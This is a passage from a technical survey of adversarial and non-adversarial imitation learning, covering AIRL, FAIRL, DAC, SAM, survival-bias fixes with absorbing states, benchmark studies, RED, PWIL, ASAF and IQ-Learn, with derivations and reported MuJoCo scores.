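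For AIRL this takes one line. With an optimal discriminator, $\ln D-\ln(1-D)=\ln(p_E/p_\pi)$, and its average over the learner's own visits is

$$\sum_{s,a}p_\pi\ln\frac{p_E}{p_\pi}=-\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_E).$$

Maximising AIRL's reward therefore minimises the "reverse" KL divergence, which is large when the learner does things the expert rarely does. The "forward" divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_\pi)$ is large when the learner leaves out things the expert does. Cloning with the log loss also minimises a forward KL divergence, but only between action probabilities in states that the expert visits, so the loss doesn't depend on which states the learner visits.

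Cloning thus differs from AIRL in two ways, and Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed each as a possible reason that adversarial methods outperform cloning. The first is that adversarial methods match states as well as actions, which would help if rewards depend more on where an agent is than on what it does there. The second is the direction of the divergence they minimise. With little data, a learner might do better to copy part of the expert's behaviour well than to cover all of it badly.

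To separate the effect of the divergence's direction from that of state matching, they built FAIRL, a variant of AIRL that minimises the forward divergence over states and actions together. FAIRL uses the same direction as cloning but matches states as AIRL does. It changes only AIRL's reward, to $-h\,e^{h}$, where $h$ is the log-odds. They trained the methods on 4, 16 and 32 demonstrations, keeping every 20th state-action pair, with three training runs for each setting.

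FAIRL performed about as well as AIRL and far better than cloning. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. On Ant the scores were 82, 6,024 and 6,607. The gap was smallest on Hopper, where cloning reached 1,435 and the other two about 3,400. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that matching states accounts for most of the advantage, and left open the hypothesis about the direction of the divergence. Testing it would require experts who perform a task in several distinct ways. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues studied such experts in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) and argued for the reverse divergence. If an expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a learner that blends the two may drive into it. They found that both cloning and GAIL often blend behaviors in this way.

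Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators given only the expert's states did almost as well as those given the actions too, which also fits the state-matching explanation. FAIRL is a less reassuring tool. In the three-pair example, its reward is −3.30 at A, which the learner visits too rarely, and 0.37 at B, which it already visits too often. One policy step on that reward would make the match worse, so any improvement has to come from the policy and discriminator interacting over many rounds. In Orsini and colleagues' comparison, FAIRL's reward did much worse than all the others, mainly with algorithms that reuse old data.

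The cloning baseline in the 2019 experiment was also surprisingly poor. With 32 demonstrations, it scored about a tenth as much as the adversarial methods on HalfCheetah, whereas Ho and Ermon's cloned policy had reached 83% of its expert's score with 25 similarly thinned demonstrations. The experts differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but cloning's results seem to have depended heavily on how the researchers trained it. Li and colleagues later found that cloning with suitable regularisation nearly matches the expert when the trajectories are complete.

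Unlike cloning, FAIRL also trains by acting in the environment, and the experiment could not separate the effect of this from the effect of state matching. A learner can match the expert's state visits only if it can find out where its own actions lead. Li and colleagues point out that a matching objective that uses only the demonstrations gives no guidance in states the expert never visited. DAgger, which adds expert queries to its rollouts, scored 8,418 on HalfCheetah with the same 32 demonstrations, close to AIRL's 8,347 and FAIRL's 8,302.

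## Cutting rollouts by reusing old data, 2018 to 2021

GAIL uses each batch of rollouts for one policy update and then discards it. In September 2018, two groups published adversarial methods that store old rollouts and keep training on them. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) introduced DAC, and *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (Blondé and Kalousis, 2018) introduced SAM (Sample-efficient Adversarial Mimic).

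### Why GAIL discards its data and how a critic keeps it

GAIL estimates the value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, by adding up the rewards that followed it in a rollout. The sum depends on every later action in that rollout, so it estimates the value of $a$ under the policy that produced the rollout. Once the policy changes, the old sum no longer estimates the value of $a$ under the current policy. Blondé and Kalousis add that taking several update steps on the same rollouts often damages the policy. The sums are also noisy, and reducing the noise usually means collecting more rollouts.

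DAC and SAM replace these sums with a critic, a neural network that learns $Q$ from single transitions. A transition records a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. Training pushes the critic towards

$$Q(s,a)\approx r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',\mu(s')),$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the action that the *current* policy would choose in $s'$. The environment's response to $a$ in $s$ does not depend on which policy chose $a$, so a transition from early in training is as valid as a new one. Both methods therefore keep their transitions in a store called a replay buffer. One round of DAC goes as follows:

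1. Run the current policy and add its transitions to the buffer.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the expert's state-action pairs from pairs drawn at random from the buffer.
3. Draw transitions from the buffer and compute their rewards with the latest discriminator.
4. Train the critic on these transitions, and adjust the policy towards actions that the critic rates more highly.

In each round, DAC makes one update for every step in the new rollout. It trains its critic and policy with TD3, an off-policy RL algorithm, while SAM uses the older, related DDPG. SAM trains its discriminator on the newest transitions first, then on the stored ones.

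Prioritised replay, a common technique in off-policy RL, stopped SAM from learning reliably. It samples more often the transitions that the critic predicts worst. Blondé and Kalousis suspect that learned rewards are the cause, since prioritised replay can then keep sampling transitions that the discriminator has wrongly scored highly.

### How many steps this saves

In one comparison, Kostrikov and colleagues cut GAIL's environment steps from 25 million to about 10 million by replacing TRPO with a later algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation). DAC cut the number of steps by a factor of 10 on average. With four demonstrations and a limit of 1 million steps, it outperformed GAIL in every environment tested. At 20 steps a second, a million steps would take a robot about 14 hours.

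SAM reached the expert's level with roughly 10 to 100 times fewer steps than GAIL on five tasks, which ranged from balancing a pole to Walker. The evidence for SAM is weaker than for DAC because SAM was run with four random seeds rather than ten and was not tested on Ant or Humanoid.

Neither method was designed to reduce the number of demonstrations, and both use more computation per environment step. SAM generally took more wall-clock time than GAIL. Blondé and Kalousis consider the extra time worthwhile for robots and cars, where interaction is expensive and can be dangerous.

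### Comparing the expert with a mixture of past policies

Old transitions are valid training data for the critic but, strictly speaking, not for the discriminator. GAIL's link to the Jensen-Shannon divergence assumes that the learner's pairs come from the current policy, but DAC's discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies that have filled the buffer. In principle, weighting each stored pair by $p_\pi(s,a)/p_R(s,a)$ would correct this, where $p_\pi$ is the pair's frequency under the current policy and $p_R$ is its frequency in the buffer. These ratios are hard to estimate and can make training very noisy. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that DAC still worked well.

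The three-pair example from the discussion of GAIL illustrates the risk. The expert visits A with frequency 0.3, and the learner began at 0.1. Suppose the learner now matches the expert, but half of the buffer still comes from its initial policy. A's frequency in the buffer is then 0.2, and the best discriminator gives it a $D$ of $0.3/(0.3+0.2)=0.6$. The learner therefore still gains by visiting A more often, even though its policy is already correct. If its frequency at A rose to 0.5 and data from this new policy replaced the newer half of the buffer, the buffer's average would be 0.3. $D$ at A would then be 0.5, the value for a perfect match, although the current policy visits A far too often.

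Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, call this a fundamental problem of DAC, because the buffer can match the expert even when the policy does not. Their method, AILBoost, uses a weighted mixture of all its stored policies as the final policy. Older policies get smaller weights, and their data in the buffer is weighted the same way. At the start of each run, AILBoost draws one policy according to these weights. The discriminator therefore evaluates the same mixture that will eventually act. AILBoost outperformed DAC on simulated control tasks, both with the simulator's state variables as input and with images. *ValueDICE* (2019) instead rewrote the objective so that it needs no samples from the current policy.

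In *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024) gave a partial guarantee for reusing old data without importance weights. They studied a simplified algorithm whose reward updates use data from only the $N$ most recent policies, which behave much like the current one if each policy update is small. They proved that the algorithm converges as long as $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the total number of updates.

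Their bound contains two errors that pull in opposite directions. The error from outdated data grows in proportion to $N-1$, while the error from having too little data shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The best compromise scales as

$$N^*\sim\Big(\frac{S}{HAB}\Big)^{1/3},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the horizon, and $B$ is the number of new rollouts per update. More states favour more reuse, while longer runs favour fresh data.

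In small grid rooms, the algorithm matched the expert after about 1,000 steps with $N=32$. With $N=1$, the on-policy case, it needed 10,000 steps in the smallest room and more in the others. The formula predicts the trend better than the exact value. For the largest room, with 81 states, 5 actions and 27 steps, it gives a value below 1 if one ignores the constants it leaves out. On three MuJoCo tasks, every $N$ above 1 beat the on-policy version. The proof does not cover reusing all past data, as DAC does, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this works in experiments.

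### Rewards that pay for surviving or for stopping

Kostrikov and colleagues also found a flaw, unrelated to reusing old data, in how adversarial methods handle the end of a run. Many tasks end early when the agent reaches a goal or falls over. Standard implementations add no reward after that point, so in effect they value the end of a run at zero. GAIL's reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, is always positive, so the agent gains by surviving, while the alternative $\ln D$ is always negative and favors ending the run as soon as possible.

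The effect can be large enough to be mistaken for imitation. On Hopper, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every pair, which makes GAIL's reward 0.69 at every step, whatever the agent does. An agent trained on this reward, without any demonstrations, scored about 1,000, which is roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning achieved. It could score this well because staying upright earns a good part of the true reward on Hopper.

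The same bias does harm in a task that the agent should finish quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from a start state to a middle state and then to the goal. A learner goes from start to middle, back to start, to middle again and then to the goal. The left half of the table below gives the best discriminator's output for these two paths and GAIL's reward, calculated with natural logarithms. The learner's detour earns 2.48, while the expert's direct path earns 1.79.

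| Step | $D$, usual method | Reward | $D$, with absorbing state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Each step after the goal | none | 0 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| **Total, expert's path** | | **1.79** | | **7.88** |
| **Total, learner's path** | | **2.48** | | **6.59** |

To correct this, DAC adds an absorbing state to both the demonstrations and the learner's rollouts. This is an artificial state that the agent enters when a run ends and never leaves, marked by an extra input that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The discriminator can then learn how much time the expert spends in this state, and the end of a run gets a learned reward instead of an automatic zero.

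The right half of the table shows what happens when every run is extended to ten steps. The expert spends eight of those steps in the absorbing state, and the learner spends six. GAIL's reward is still positive everywhere, but finishing early now earns more reward than going in a circle. In a survival task, the same correction discourages falling, because an expert that rarely falls rarely enters the absorbing state, so the discriminator gives that state a low reward.

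Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated Kuka robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another. They recorded 600 demonstrations from people using a virtual-reality controller. With GAIL's reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely, while DAC learned the tasks quickly.

Researchers disagreed about whether a reward that can take either sign could overcome both biases on its own. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that it can. AIRL's log-odds reward can take either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues had found that it still needs the absorbing state, because early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end its runs early. But adding the absorbing state requires changes to the environment's code and,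 as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out, turns a task of finite length into an infinite one.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that expose the bias. In both, the agent can keep moving between two states or end the run. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always prolongs its runs does well on the first and badly on the second.

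### Half a million trained agents

By 2021 the newer methods differed from GAIL in so many details that it was unclear which differences produced the gains. Orsini and colleagues trained half a million agents with one program that had more than 50 adjustable settings. They first tried about 12,000 random combinations of these settings on each of ten tasks. In the main stage, they dropped the clearly poor options and tried about 25,000 more combinations.

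Five of the tasks were MuJoCo's HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, with demonstrations from trained agents. The other five used a simulated five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Trained agents demonstrated all three skills, and people also demonstrated opening the door and hammering the nail. Each task came with 11 demonstrations, thinned to every 20th pair.

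Orsini and colleagues measured each agent's true reward at ten points during training and averaged the results, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert. An agent that learned quickly therefore scored higher than one that reached the same level late. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a user could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings.

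PPO was much less sample-efficient than the off-policy algorithms TD3, SAC and D4PG, which performed about equally well. The best settings kept all the old data for both the discriminator and the critic. Mixing data from old and current policies worries theorists, but it did no visible harm on these tasks, and keeping more old data was usually better. The best configuration used each transition 256 times on average. Starting from a cloned policy helped very little.

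The reward comparison confirmed the survival bias. In five of the ten tasks, runs vary in length and longer runs tend to be better. GAIL's always-positive reward did much better than the others on those tasks when there was no absorbing state. Adding the absorbing state removed that advantage, which suggests that much of the apparent imitation had come from the bonus for staying alive. With the absorbing state and demonstrations from trained agents, $\ln D$ was only slightly behind AIRL's reward.

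The findings on regularisation corrected an earlier claim in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020). The paper argued that the off-policy version performs well only if the learned reward is locally Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the input can change the reward only by a limited amount. A common way to encourage this is a gradient penalty on the discriminator, which both DAC and SAM use.

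Orsini and colleagues got excellent results without any explicit regulariser on the four easier MuJoCo tasks. Regularisation mattered on Humanoid and the hand tasks, where spectral normalisation did best overall. This method limits how strongly each layer of the network can amplify its input. Dropout and weight decay did about as well as the gradient penalty. Both are standard in supervised learning, but researchers had rarely if ever tried them here.

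The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Blondé and colleagues used a single set of hyperparameters. In the later study, Orsini and colleagues found that an unregularised discriminator did best when its learning rate was at least a hundred times lower than the policy's, and they suspect that such slow learning restrains the discriminator much as a regulariser does.

Input normalisation, which rescales each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, often mattered more than the choice of reward or RL algorithm. It greatly improved results in some environments and worsened them in others, and no version of it was best everywhere. When published methods normalise differently, part of the difference in their results may therefore come from normalisation.

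Orsini and colleagues used the true reward to choose the settings, so all these rankings depend on it. Someone who uses imitation learning because they have no reward cannot tune a method this way.

### Why human demonstrations changed the ranking

Several of these findings reversed with human demonstrations of the door and hammer tasks. GAIL's reward worked better than AIRL's, smaller discriminators did better, regularisation helped more, and leaving the expert's actions out of the discriminator's input improved the results.

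Orsini and colleagues offer several reasons. People pause to think, so in a given state they may do nothing far more often than they take the useful action. They may base their actions on earlier events as well as the current state. In these recordings they decided when the task was finished, whereas the learner's runs always lasted 200 steps. Fitting the same movement into a different number of steps requires a different speed, so the recorded actions can mislead the learner.

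Under these conditions, the learner may be unable to match the expert exactly, and the divergence determines which approximate match it aims for. The reverse KL divergence behind AIRL's reward becomes infinite if the learner visits even one state that the expert never visits, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence behind GAIL's has an upper limit. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit helps when some mismatch is unavoidable.

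The explanation is plausible, but it is based on two tasks, and the scores make it harder to judge. The human demonstrations scored far below those from trained agents: 796 against 2,882 on the door task and 3,071 against 12,794 on the hammer task. Some of the hammer demonstrations were probably failures, and people sometimes stopped before the door was fully open, where the reward is highest. After subtracting a random policy's score, the best imitating agents scored 3.7 times as high as the humans on the door task and 5.6 times as high on the hammer task. Some settings may therefore have ranked highly because they helped the agent outperform the people it was copying. Even so, the reversals are good reason to doubt rankings based only on demonstrations from trained agents, which most benchmarks in the field use.

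### Saving demonstrations instead

Another line of work kept the adversary but tried to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Jung, Lee and Yoon, 2024) is an example. Its title is almost the same as that of Blondé and Kalousis's earlier paper, which uses "sample-efficient" to mean needing fewer environment steps.

Their method uses self-supervised learning, which gets extra training signals from the data itself. Two networks, called encoders, turn states and actions into internal representations, which the discriminator takes as input instead of the raw values. The encoders are trained to make the next state's representation predictable from the current state and action. They also learn to give similar representations to a state-action pair and a corrupted copy of it. The method makes the copy by swapping some of the pair's values with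 those of one other pair, which keeps the result more realistic than mixing values from many pairs.

With 100 expert state-action pairs on MuJoCo, the method improved on existing adversarial methods by a relative 39%. One hundred pairs is less than one full demonstration, although GAIL's smallest data sets for the walking tasks were only about twice as large. The learner still trains by acting in the environment, and needing fewer demonstrations does not by itself reduce the number of rollouts.

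### Off-policy adversarial imitation in 2025 and 2026

Off-policy training is now routine in new adversarial methods on the standard simulated tasks. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses TD3 and a replay buffer much as DAC did, and focuses on improving the measure of distance between states. The method first trains a network on a small set of random movements to learn which states are easy to reach from which others. It then reaches expert-level performance from a single demonstration that contains states but no actions. Because its reward always lies between 0 and 1 and the published algorithm includes no absorbing state, a survival bonus may account for some of its success on tasks where a fall ends the run.

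Seven years after DAC and SAM, *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) again attributes GAIL's inefficiency to TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, and proposes an off-policy replacement.

Robotics has been slower to switch, because engineers usually train in simulators that run many copies of a robot at once. These simulators generate environment steps quickly, and PPO is easy to scale up. Several recent systems therefore reuse old data only for the discriminator. *ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, trains its discriminator from a replay buffer and its policy with PPO. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies from a teacher's recorded runs, does something similar. It cautions that replaying data for the discriminator does not make the method off-policy, since the policy learns only from current rollouts.

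Other humanoid systems are fully off-policy. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) combines a discriminator with a buffer of 5 million transitions and 50 parallel simulations. *BFM-Zero* (2025) extends the approach to massively parallel simulation, using a recipe from FastTD3, a version of TD3 for ordinary RL with a given reward. In that setting, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that off-policy algorithms can now train faster than PPO even when simulated data is easy to generate, because they reuse data that PPO would discard.

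## Methods that remove the adversary, 2019 to 2026

Reusing old data cut the number of environment steps, but the policy and the discriminator were still trained to move the same objective in opposite directions. The solution is a saddle point, where neither can do better by changing only its own choice, and gradient steps do not always reach it. For example, suppose one player chooses $x$ to lower the objective $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to raise it. The saddle point is at $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they spiral away from it, and after 500 steps they are about twelve times as far away as when they started.

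The convergence proof for generative adversarial networks assumes that the discriminator is trained to its optimum in every round and that the generator changes only slightly. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, point out that adversarial imitation learning needs the same conditions, because the discriminator's rewards are valid only for the current policy.

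From 2019, several groups tried imitation learning without adversarial training. This did not necessarily reduce the data needed. Of the replacements described here, only O-NAIL and the offline version of IQ-Learn can train without rollouts.

### Rewards fixed before training

The most direct replacement is to compute a reward from the demonstrations once and then run ordinary RL on it. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation* (RED), based such a reward on the support of the expert's policy, meaning the set of state-action pairs that the expert can produce. With a few discrete actions, a reward of 1 on the support and 0 elsewhere would be enough. With continuous actions, a learner would almost never hit the support by chance, so the reward has to fall off gradually. RED achieves this in three steps:

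1. Create a neural network with random weights that turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers, and freeze it.
2. Train a second network to reproduce those numbers, using only the expert's pairs.
3. For any new pair, measure the squared error $L(s,a)$ between the two networks and give the reward $e^{-\sigma L(s,a)}$, where $\sigma$ is a constant.

The second network is accurate near its training data and inaccurate elsewhere, so the reward is close to 1 for expert-like pairs and lower for others. If the second network copied the first perfectly, the reward would be 1 everywhere, but Wang and colleagues did not see this with standard training.

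With four demonstrations and at most 5 million environment steps, RED scored 3,626 on Hopper, 4,481 on Walker, 3,553 on Ant and 3,072 on HalfCheetah. The reported GAIL scores on the same tasks, in the same order, were 3,614, 4,878, 3,187 and 4,516. These match the scores Ho and Ermon published for 25 million steps of training, so the two methods may have had different experts and step budgets. RED also had to start from a cloned policy on HalfCheetah and Ant, while GAIL could start from a random one. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because GAIL's changing reward encourages exploration.

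RED did best on a simulated driving task with a single human demonstration. The car had to avoid obstacles on a straight track, and the score was the distance it covered without a collision, up to 7,485 for the whole track. All the methods started from a cloned policy. Over five runs, RED averaged 4,825 and GAIL 795, below the 1,033 from cloning alone. GAIL's policy would learn to avoid an obstacle and then lose the skill when the discriminator changed. However, RED's reward included an extra penalty for ending a run far from the demonstrated behaviour, which may explain part of the gap.

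*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that RED performs worse when expert data is sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that RED can also perform poorly when the learner starts far from the expert. With a support reward, the learner can earn full reward by repeating one small part of the expert's behaviour, so it has no reason to reproduce the rest.

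*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL), by Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), dealt with that last problem by letting the learner use up the demonstrations. It trains the learner to reduce the Wasserstein distance between its state-action pairs and the expert's. If the learner's pairs are piles of earth and the expert's pairs are holes, this distance is the least carrying needed to fill the holes. The best plan depends on where all the piles are, so it can't be computed until the run ends, and PWIL uses a greedy plan instead. When the learner's run and the demonstration data have the same number of pairs, PWIL finds the nearest unused expert pair at each step, turns the distance into a reward, and removes that pair until the next run.

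Suppose the expert's states lie at 0 and 3 on a line, and the learner visits 2 and then 5. The greedy plan matches 2 with 3, a distance of 1, and then has to match 5 with 0, a distance of 5. The best plan matches 2 with 0 and 5 with 3, for a total of 4 instead of 6. The greedy total is never below the best total, so a learner that makes the greedy total small also makes the true distance small.

Dadashi and colleagues call PWIL's reward offline because it depends only on the demonstrations and the current run, so no network has to learn it from rollouts. The policy still needs rollouts, and it trained for 1 million environment steps on most tasks and 2.5 million on Humanoid, using 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations thinned to every 20th pair. With a single demonstration, PWIL averaged a score above 7,000 on Humanoid, where DAC did poorly even after an exhaustive search over settings. They point out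 that a score of 7,000 means the body runs, whereas other papers treat Humanoid as solved at 5,000, which corresponds to standing.

PWIL also finished ahead of DAC on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah, level on Walker and behind on Reacher, but DAC learned in fewer steps on HalfCheetah, Ant and Reacher. Dadashi and colleagues reply that tuning DAC's discriminator takes environment steps too, which is a fair point because published learning curves leave out tuning runs. PWIL's reward has only two settings, but it also needs a sensible distance between state-action pairs. By default, PWIL divides each variable by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, and without this scaling performance fell on every task except Hopper. Performance also dropped clearly on Ant, Walker and HalfCheetah when Dadashi and colleagues let the learner reuse expert pairs without limit, as a support reward does.

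RED's and PWIL's rewards are always positive, so they can favour longer runs, as GAIL's can. PWIL was tested on a door-opening task where the run ended once the door was open, so a survival bonus would have worked against success. The learner still opened the door consistently after 1.5 million steps, using only images from 25 human demonstrations, without the actions.

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, kept a discriminator but trained it only once. They started from an equation that every occupancy measure satisfies: the visits to a state equal the runs that start there plus the arrivals from earlier states. This resembles the equation for a critic, except that it works backwards in time. They reversed it and showed that, for a deterministic policy, the solutions to both equations are positive at the same state-action pairs,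 those containing the policy's own action. A critic can then learn the solution to the reversed equation with a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other.

D2-Imitation trains a classifier to recognise the expert's actions, using the demonstrated state-action pairs and the same states paired with random actions. The classifier then sorts each new transition into one of two replay buffers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and an off-policy algorithm learns from both. SQIL had already used these rewards, but it gave 0 to everything the learner did. D2-Imitation still needs rollouts, though Sun and colleagues report that it was more sample-efficient than several off-policy adversarial methods. Its weakness is that the classifier trains only on demonstrated states, so it has to extrapolate when the learner drifts into unfamiliar ones, where a reliable reward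 is most needed.

### Solving one side of the contest with a formula

If one player's best move in an adversarial game has a formula, only the other player has to learn. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning is close to this case. Against a single policy, the reward weights of length at most 1 that are worst for the learner point from the learner's feature expectations towards the expert's. Under those weights, the expert outscores the learner by the distance between the two feature expectations, so the learner can reduce that distance directly.

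*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) uses this approach with neural networks. Successor features are feature expectations that start from a given state and action, and the method updates the policy to match its successor features to the expert's. It learns the features alongside the policy, whereas Abbeel and Ng chose theirs by hand. It still needs data from the environment to estimate what its own policy does. The guarantee holds only if the features can express the expert's true reward, which designers cannot generally ensure without privileged information.

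Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (ASAF), built the policy into the discriminator. For a whole run $\tau$, their discriminator is

$$D(\tau)=\frac{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\prod_t\pi_G(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_G$ is the policy that produced the current rollouts and $\tilde\pi$ is a new policy, the only part that training changes. The full probability of a run also includes the environment's transition probabilities, but these are the same in every term and cancel. The best possible discriminator is $p_E/(p_E+p_G)$, with the probabilities of the run under the expert and under $\pi_G$, so this formula can reach it only when $\tilde\pi$ behaves like the expert.

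Suppose that in one state the current policy turns left with probability 0.5 and the expert with probability 0.9. The best value of $D$ for "left" is $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, about 0.64, and the formula gives that value only if $\tilde\pi$ turns left with probability 0.9. Training the classifier therefore also trains the policy. ASAF then uses $\tilde\pi$ to collect new rollouts and repeats the process, with no reward, critic or policy gradient.

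With 10 demonstrations on small control tasks, ASAF quickly reached the expert's level and stayed there, while GAIL, AIRL and SQIL sometimes reached it and then got worse. Stability matters because a user without a reward cannot tell when to stop training. On MuJoCo, with 25 demonstrations, the long and uneven runs made it difficult to learn from whole runs. ASAF-1, a version that treats each transition as a separate run, did well on all the tasks tested.

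Barde and colleagues write that ASAF-1 does not suffer from compounding errors because it also trains on the learner's own rollouts. Its objective only partly supports this claim. In a state the expert never visits, the objective makes the actions the learner tried less likely but does not show which action leads back to states the expert visits. The formula for single transitions also assumes that the learner and expert already visit the same states equally often.

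The hardest test was Pommerman, a game in which the agent had to corner a randomly moving opponent and eliminate it with bombs. With 150 demonstrations, every version of ASAF outperformed GAIL, AIRL and SQIL. Behaviour cloning, which used no rollouts, also outperformed those three.

### Is AIRL adversarial?

AIRL's discriminator also contains the policy, and Arenz and Neumann argue that this makes AIRL a non-adversarial method. Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that produced the latest rollouts and $p_{\text{old}}$ for its visit frequencies. When AIRL's discriminator is optimal, its learned function is $f=\ln(p_E/p_{\text{old}})+\ln\pi_{\text{old}}$. The new policy maximises the average of $f-\ln\pi$, which is

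$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_{\text{old}}(s,a)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

The reward's first term is higher for pairs that the old policy visited too rarely. The second is a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. Arenz and Neumann derived this kind of reward from an upper bound on the reverse KL divergence. Each round lowers the bound and then tightens it around the new policy. They proved that, with an optimal discriminator, the process converges even if the policy changes a lot in each round, as long as the policy improves on the current reward.

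The three-pair example shows the effect if A, B and C are the actions in a one-step task. A learner that fully optimised GAIL's reward would always choose A. Under AIRL, $f$ equals $\ln p_E$, and the policy that maximises the average of $f-\ln\pi$ chooses A, B and C with the expert's probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. In longer tasks, changing the policy also changes which states the learner visits, so one round is not enough.

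On this account, a method is adversarial if its reward becomes invalid when the policy changes. The label is a poor guide to how a method works in practice or how much data it needs, since AIRL still trains a discriminator and a policy in turn and needs about as many rollouts as GAIL. The argument also applies to fewer systems than it seems to, because many later versions of AIRL omit the $\ln\pi$ term from the discriminator, which removes the penalty that the proof relies on.

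Arenz and Neumann used the same framework to design O-NAIL, which trains from demonstrations alone. It resembles ValueDICE but has no saddle point. In their simulated robot experiments, it outperformed both ValueDICE and behaviour cloning. It seemed to work best with many policy and discriminator updates per round, whereas adversarial theory requires small steps.

### IQ-Learn, one function for reward and policy

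Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, solved the policy's side of the contest with a formula. They started from the general inverse RL problem that Ho and Ermon had used,

$$\max_r\,\min_\pi\;\;\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}[r]-\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\psi(r).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, the average of $-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ over the state-action pairs it visits, and $\psi$ is a penalty on the reward. The frequencies are discounted, so step $t$, counted from 0, has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The derivation has four steps.

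1. Replace the reward with $Q$. Define the value of a state as $V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)-\ln\pi(a\mid s)]$. The critic's equation is $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$, and solving it for the reward gives $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$. For a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one $Q$, so searching over $Q$ loses nothing.

2. Simplify the learner's terms. With this substitution, $\mathbb{E}_{p_\pi}[r]+\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ becomes the average of $V^\pi(s)-\gamma V^\pi(s')$ over the learner's run. The value subtracted at one step is added back at the next, so everything cancels except the value of the start state, $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s_0)]$.

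3. Solve for the policy. For a given $Q$, the best policy is $\pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}$. Any other policy has a lower value, by exactly its KL divergence from $\pi_Q$ in that state. The value under $\pi_Q$ is $V^*(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$.

4. Put $\pi_Q$ back into the objective. The inner minimisation disappears, and what remains is

$$\max_Q\;\;\mathbb{E}_{p_E}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_0)],$$

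where the function $\phi$ comes from the penalty. Garg and colleagues mostly used $\phi(x)=x-x^2/4\alpha$, which penalises large rewards and corresponds to a measure called the $\chi^2$ divergence.

A single $Q$ function gives both the policy and the reward. If two actions in a state have $Q$ values of 2 and 0, the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. If the first action leads to a state with a value of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reward for that action is $2 - 0.9 \times 1 = 1.1$.

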